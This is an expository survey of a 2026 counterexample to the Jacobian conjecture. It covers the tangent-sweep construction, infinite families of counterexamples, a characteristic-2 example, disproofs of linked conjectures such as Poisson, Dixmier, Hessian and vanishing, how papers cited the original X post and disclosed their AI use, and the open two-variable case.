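Each choice of x, y and z gives exactly one allowed pair of factors, and every allowed pair arises this way. Multiplying the factors gives c = xg, b = xk + uh and a = uk/2, which are Alpöge's three polynomials.

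Zepeda-Rodriguez and colleagues had accounted for the terms in the formulas but left the coefficients as an open problem. Tao's calculation accounts for both. For example, the 3 in the third polynomial is the only number that lets the planes join at x = 0.

The choice of the t² coefficient matters because fixing the t³ coefficient instead would make xg a nonzero constant, so x could never be zero and the space would have a hole. Tao sorted all conditions of this type into three classes and found that only the class containing Alpöge's condition gives ordinary space. He wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

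*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine space* (2026) states the condition without coordinates. The perfect cubes form a curve in the space of all cubics. The cubics whose t² coefficient is zero form a flat space that touches this curve at one point and crosses it at another. The paper credits the theorem to Alpöge and Andy Jiang.

### Tangent lines to a curve

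Speyer's picture uses a plane curve in place of the factors. Suppose c is not zero, and put w = ct, X = bc and Y = ac². The cubic equation becomes

w³ − 2w² + Xw − 2Y = 0.

For a fixed w, this equation describes a straight line in the plane with coordinates X and Y. These lines are the tangents of a single curve, traced by the point (4w − 3w², w² − w³) as w varies. The three roots for a given output correspond to three tangents through one point of the plane. Gao compares this to a point outside a parabola, which lies on two of the parabola's tangents.

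The curve has a sharp point, or cusp, at (4/3, 4/27). Outputs with a triple root correspond to the cusp, and outputs with a double root correspond to other points of the curve.

Speyer called the construction a tangent sweep. Choose a tangent by its w, move along it by an amount g, and note where you arrive. This sends pairs (g, w) to points of the plane, usually three to one. Its Jacobian determinant is 2g, which is zero on the curve itself, so the sweep is not a Keller map. The third variable makes it possible to cancel that factor. Gao breaks the whole map into five steps, and the determinants of the steps multiply:

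| Step | Determinant |
|---|---|
| Replace (x, y, z) by (x, xy, x²z) | x³ |
| Pass to x, g = 2 − 3xy − x²z and u = 1 + xy | 1 |
| Replace u by w = gu | g |
| Sweep (g, w) to (X, Y), and replace x by c = gx | 2g² |
| Divide, to get c, X/c and Y/c² | 1/(gx)³ |

The product is 2. Listing the outputs in Alpöge's order reverses the sign and gives −2.

The last step divides by c, so the result is a polynomial map only if the divisions leave no remainder. X must be divisible by gx, and Y by the square of gx. For given formulas for g and u, these requirements are linear equations in the coefficients of the curve, and the curve above satisfies them.

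Tangent sweeps come from nineteenth-century geometry, and rational maps with constant determinant were known from Vitushkin's work. The new ingredient was a curve for which the division leaves no denominators.

### Larger families

A. Gallagher, working with GPT-5.6, had an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July, the day after the post. In Gao's terms, the family comes from using curves of higher degree, so that the equation for w has degree d and a typical output has d inputs. Gallagher's preprint, on the open repository Zenodo, gives a three-variable counterexample for every d from three up. Campbell had shown that a Keller map cannot be two-to-one, which rules out d = 2.

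As before, an output has as many inputs as its equation has simple roots, at least where c is not zero. When d = 4, an output has two inputs if its equation has one double root, one input if it has a triple root, and none if it has two double roots.

Each of these maps can be made into a counterexample in any higher dimension by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged, as Pissolato and others had pointed out for Alpöge's. Gao wanted examples that make real use of the extra dimensions. He replaced the plane curve with a surface or its higher-dimensional counterpart, and the curve's tangents with lines, one chosen at each point of the new shape. This gave two maps in four variables and two in five. A typical output comes from five inputs in one of the four-variable maps and ten in the other, and from six and twelve in the five-variable maps.

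He then had to show that they were not just three-variable examples with an idle variable added, which a polynomial change of coordinates can hide. One of his arguments uses outputs with an unusual number of inputs. If a map has an idle variable, changing that variable's value does not change the number of inputs, so these outputs come in whole lines. But one of Gao's four-variable maps has an output with exactly one input, and no nearby output has just one. No change of coordinates could produce such an isolated output from a map with an idle variable.

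One of the five-variable maps failed the test because, after a change of coordinates, it splits into a four-variable map and an idle variable. The four-variable map, which has determinant −54 and six inputs for a typical output, does not reduce any further. Gao does not claim that his method always works, because each new case requires solving the conditions that make the divisions exact.

None of these examples shows how common counterexamples are. *On mappings with Jacobian one* (2026), written in July, considers all maps in a given number of variables with determinant 1 and degree up to some limit. Any limit of invertible maps in this collection is also invertible, so no invertible map lies very close to a counterexample. Once Alpöge's map is rescaled to have determinant 1, any small enough change that preserves the determinant and stays within the degree limit therefore gives another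 counterexample.

The collection of maps with determinant 1 may consist of several pieces, and in each piece either every map is invertible or almost every map is a counterexample. If there were only one piece for maps in three variables of degree up to 7, a typical map in it would violate the conjecture, but nobody has shown that there is only one. *On endomorphisms of affine spaces and the Jacobian problem* (2026), which Vasiu, Borisov and Gabber developed from their 2025 draft, proves the weaker statement that the pieces together form a connected set.

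### Van den Essen's derivation without AI

Van den Essen asked in September how a person could have found the map with elementary mathematics. He started from a remark his former student Stefan Maubach had made on the phone on 20 July. The third polynomial in Alpöge's map is a product, x(2 − 3xy − x²z), and no component of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of two non-constant polynomials. Applying the inverse map would turn that product into a single variable, which cannot be factored this way.

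This proves, without using the three colliding points, that Alpöge's map has no inverse. It also suggests searching for counterexamples by picking a polynomial that factors, then looking for two others that complete it to a Keller map.

In two variables the simplest candidate is x + x²y, or x(1 + xy). But this polynomial has degree 3, and Arne Magnus proved in 1955 that a Keller map of the plane is invertible if either component has prime degree. Van den Essen then tried x + x²y + x³z in three variables. He assumed that the other two components have the forms A + Bz and C + Dz, where A, B, C and D are polynomials in x and y.

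The determinant is then a quadratic polynomial in z, and he dealt with its coefficients one at a time:

1. The z² coefficient vanishes if B = u³ and D = xu² for some polynomial u.
2. The z coefficient forces u to be 1 plus a multiple of x, and the simplest choice is u = 1 + λxy, with a number λ still to be found. It also suggests that A is y² times a polynomial in u, and C is y times one.
3. The part without z has to be constant. This leads to 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, whose only solution is λ = −2/3.

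The resulting determinant is −1/9. Rescaling the variables and the outputs turns the map into Alpöge's, so van den Essen had not found a new example.

A good undergraduate could carry out each step, which supports the 2017 comment that someone might simply write down a formula. But van den Essen took the shape of his third component from the map he was trying to explain, and he writes that at first he assumed it was too much to hope for. He chose the simplest option every time, and before July nobody had reason to think these would all work.

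He also found that his first idea, x + x²y, was more useful than he had thought. A small change of coordinates makes it a component of the three-variable map, although Magnus's theorem rules it out as a component in the plane.

### Where 1 + 1 = 0

Alpöge's formulas refute the conjecture over every number system that contains the fractions. Mathematicians also study systems of characteristic p, where p is a prime number and adding p ones together gives 0. When p = 2, the map's determinant, −2, equals 0, so the map is not a Keller map.

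The original conjecture fails trivially in these systems. In characteristic 2, the derivative of x + x² is 1 + 2x = 1, yet the polynomial sends both 0 and 1 to 0. Kossivi Adjamagbo therefore proposed adding the condition that p does not divide the number of inputs, suitably counted, that give a typical output.

On 24 July Huq-Kuruvilla (2026), in *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture*, refuted this version for p = 2 with the map

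(x + x²y, y + xz + x²yz, z + x²z²).

The map's Jacobian determinant is 1, and it sends (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) to the same point, (0, 1, 0). Anyone can check this using the rule that 1 + 1 = 0 in characteristic 2. The map comes from the same factoring of a cubic, with the t² coefficient and the resultant both set to 1. It is three-to-one, and 3 is not divisible by the characteristic.

### The linked conjectures

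Over the decades, mathematicians had proved that several conjectures besides the Gaussian Moments Conjecture would imply the Jacobian conjecture. Its disproof meant that these were false too, at least in some number of variables. Explicit counterexamples to them followed, often in fewer variables than the old theorems gave.

| Conjecture | What it claimed | False by known theorems | Explicit counterexample |
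|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | A polynomial map of n positions and n momenta that preserves the bracket of classical mechanics has an inverse | n = 3 and up | n = 2 |
| Dixmier | A map of the nth Weyl algebra to itself that respects its operations has an inverse | n = 3 and up | n = 4 |
| Hessian | If a polynomial's table of second derivatives has a constant, nonzero determinant, its first derivatives form an invertible map | 6 variables | 6, then 5 variables |
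| Vanishing | If certain derivatives of a polynomial's powers are all zero, related ones are zero from some power on | Some number of variables | 28 variables |

Alpöge had already remarked that his counterexample also disproved the Poisson and Dixmier conjectures. The Poisson example came first. A standard construction turns his map into a Poisson counterexample with three position and three momentum variables, and on 21 July Long (2026) reduced this to two of each in *An Explicit Counterexample to the Rank-Two Poisson Conjecture*.

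Long added one variable to Alpöge's map, changed coordinates, and then had to add a 137-term correction to make the map preserve the bracket. The longest of the four resulting polynomials has 139 terms and degree 23. The first is x(2 − 3xq), where q is the second position variable. Because this polynomial is a product, the map has no inverse, by the argument van den Essen later used. Long also found the three inputs that share one output and checked the formulas with two separate programs.

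In an appendix, he used the same polynomials to build a non-invertible map from the fourth Weyl algebra to itself. The Dixmier conjecture was already known to be false for that algebra, so the appendix only added explicit formulas.

The six-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture is the polynomial pa + qb + rc, where a, b and c are Alpöge's polynomials and p, q and r are new variables. Its derivatives with respect to p, q and r are a, b and c, and the determinant of its matrix of second derivatives is −(−2)² = −4. When p, q and r are zero, the other three first derivatives vanish, so all six first derivatives take the same values at the three points from the post. Guowu Meng, who had linked the two conjectures in the early 2000s, and Liang Yang obtained counterexamples in six variables and then in five, according to Michiel de Bondt's *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic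 Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture*.

De Bondt's own subject was the vanishing conjecture, which Wenhua Zhao proposed in 2007. It uses the Laplace operator, which adds up a polynomial's second derivatives with respect to each variable. Zhao conjectured that if applying the operator m times to Pᵐ gives zero for every m, where P is a polynomial, then applying it m times to Pᵐ⁺¹ also gives zero once m is large enough. He had proved that this is equivalent to the Jacobian conjecture when both are taken in all dimensions. The July counterexample therefore disproved the vanishing conjecture too, but did not provide a convenient example. De Bondt constructed one in 28 variables in October.

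De Bondt also carried out the classical reduction to degree 3, which adds variables. The reduction in an earlier preprint used 39 variables for Alpöge's map. De Bondt got this down to 14, then learned that Roy van Rijn had reached 12, and found essentially the same 12-variable map himself.

For Drużkowski's even more special maps, de Bondt's count of variables fell from 123 to 99, 98, 91 and finally 90. The number 91 amused de Bondt, because in 2006 van den Essen had emailed leading researchers an April Fools' joke that de Bondt had found a counterexample in 91 variables.

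### Citing a post, and disclosing AI

All these papers depend on a result whose only primary source is an untitled post on X, and they cite it in different ways. *On mappings with Jacobian one* uses the post's opening words as the title, "Hello there the Jacobian conjecture is false", followed by "X post" and the date 20 July. Van den Essen makes up a conventional title, *A counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture in dimension three*, calls the post an announcement and dates it 19 July. Huq-Kuruvilla gives the web address and the access date.

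Authors also assigned credit differently. Huq-Kuruvilla wrote that "Anthropic" had shown the conjecture to be false. Shaska wrote that Alpöge had announced the map and that it was credited to Fable. Long also named Mathew, citing Buzzard's account, in which Mathew suggested the problem and Fable found the counterexample. Mboya and colleagues attributed the description by marked roots to Alpöge's announcement, although the post gives only the formulas, the determinant and the three points.

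Most of the papers reprint the formulas from the post, so later readers will be able to check the result even if the post disappears. The explanation was easier to lose because for weeks it existed mainly on blogs. In August, *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine space* included an account of the explanation in an appendix because it did "not yet seem to appear in the published literature".

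Several authors disclosed how they had used AI, as the Leiden Declaration calls for. Tao wrote that he had discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. Huq-Kuruvilla stated that his whole text resulted from a discussion with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, that he had verified the proof himself, and that the transcripts were available on request. In July, Gao disclosed that Fable had helped with his proofs and writing. In the November revision, he added that Codex had helped review and check the mathematics and had helped with the results on disguised examples.

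In a statement that theHigherGeometer quoted on Mastodon, Vasiu complained about AI models and the 2025 draft, which he said had been put online without his knowledge. He also said that a 37-page AI-written file a student sent him had led him to correct a typo in one of the theorems.

### The two-variable case

The conjecture was still open for two variables in November. Gao wrote in the 4 November revision that the new counterexamples do not affect that case.

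The tangent sweep is a map of the plane with determinant 2g. Alpöge's map uses a third variable to remove the factor g, so the same construction does not work with only two variables.

Quadratics with a marked root do not help either. Two linear factors, xt − u and gt − h, have four coefficients, so two conditions would leave the right number of dimensions, two. One condition fixes the resultant, ug − xh, and the other applies to the product of the factors. Up to changes of variable, there are two choices for the condition on the product. Fixing its leading coefficient makes xg a nonzero constant, so x can never be zero. Fixing its middle coefficient, together with the resultant, fixes both ug and xh, at least one of which is nonzero. In both cases, some coefficient of the factors can never be zero, so the pairs do not fill a plane.

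The Poisson conjecture also remains open in its smallest case, n = 1. With one position variable and one momentum variable, the Poisson bracket of two polynomials is their Jacobian determinant, so this case is the same as the two-variable Jacobian conjecture.

Vasiu and his coauthors found two-variable counterexamples to Adjamagbo's characteristic-p version of the conjecture for every prime p. These do not settle the two-variable case over the complex numbers, because maps in characteristic p can use terms such as xᵖ, whose derivative is zero.

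The same paper also has a positive result, which theHigherGeometer singled out as solid. A Keller map of the plane has an inverse if it can be carried out by first placing the plane in three-dimensional space as a surface that does not cross itself, except possibly at a specific finite set of points, and then dropping one coordinate. The same holds with more variables. The condition is restrictive, since a surface in space usually crosses itself along whole curves.

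*Some arithmetical aspects of the two dimensional Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), from October, approaches the problem through whole numbers, building on a theorem that Nguyen Van Chau published in 2022. The maps involved are Keller maps of the plane that have whole-number coefficients and determinant 1 and send (0, 0) to itself. The two-variable conjecture over the rational numbers is equivalent to the claim that every such map has two equal outputs at some whole-number point other than (0, 0). The map (x + y², y) has such a point at (0, 1), where both outputs are 1.

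One direction is easy, because if the map has an inverse, the inverse also has whole-number coefficients and so sends (1, 1) to such a point. Chau proved the converse and extended the equivalence to any larger number of variables. Since the conjecture is false in three variables, some three-variable map of this kind has outputs that all agree at no whole-number point except the origin. Finding such a map in two variables would disprove the conjecture there too.
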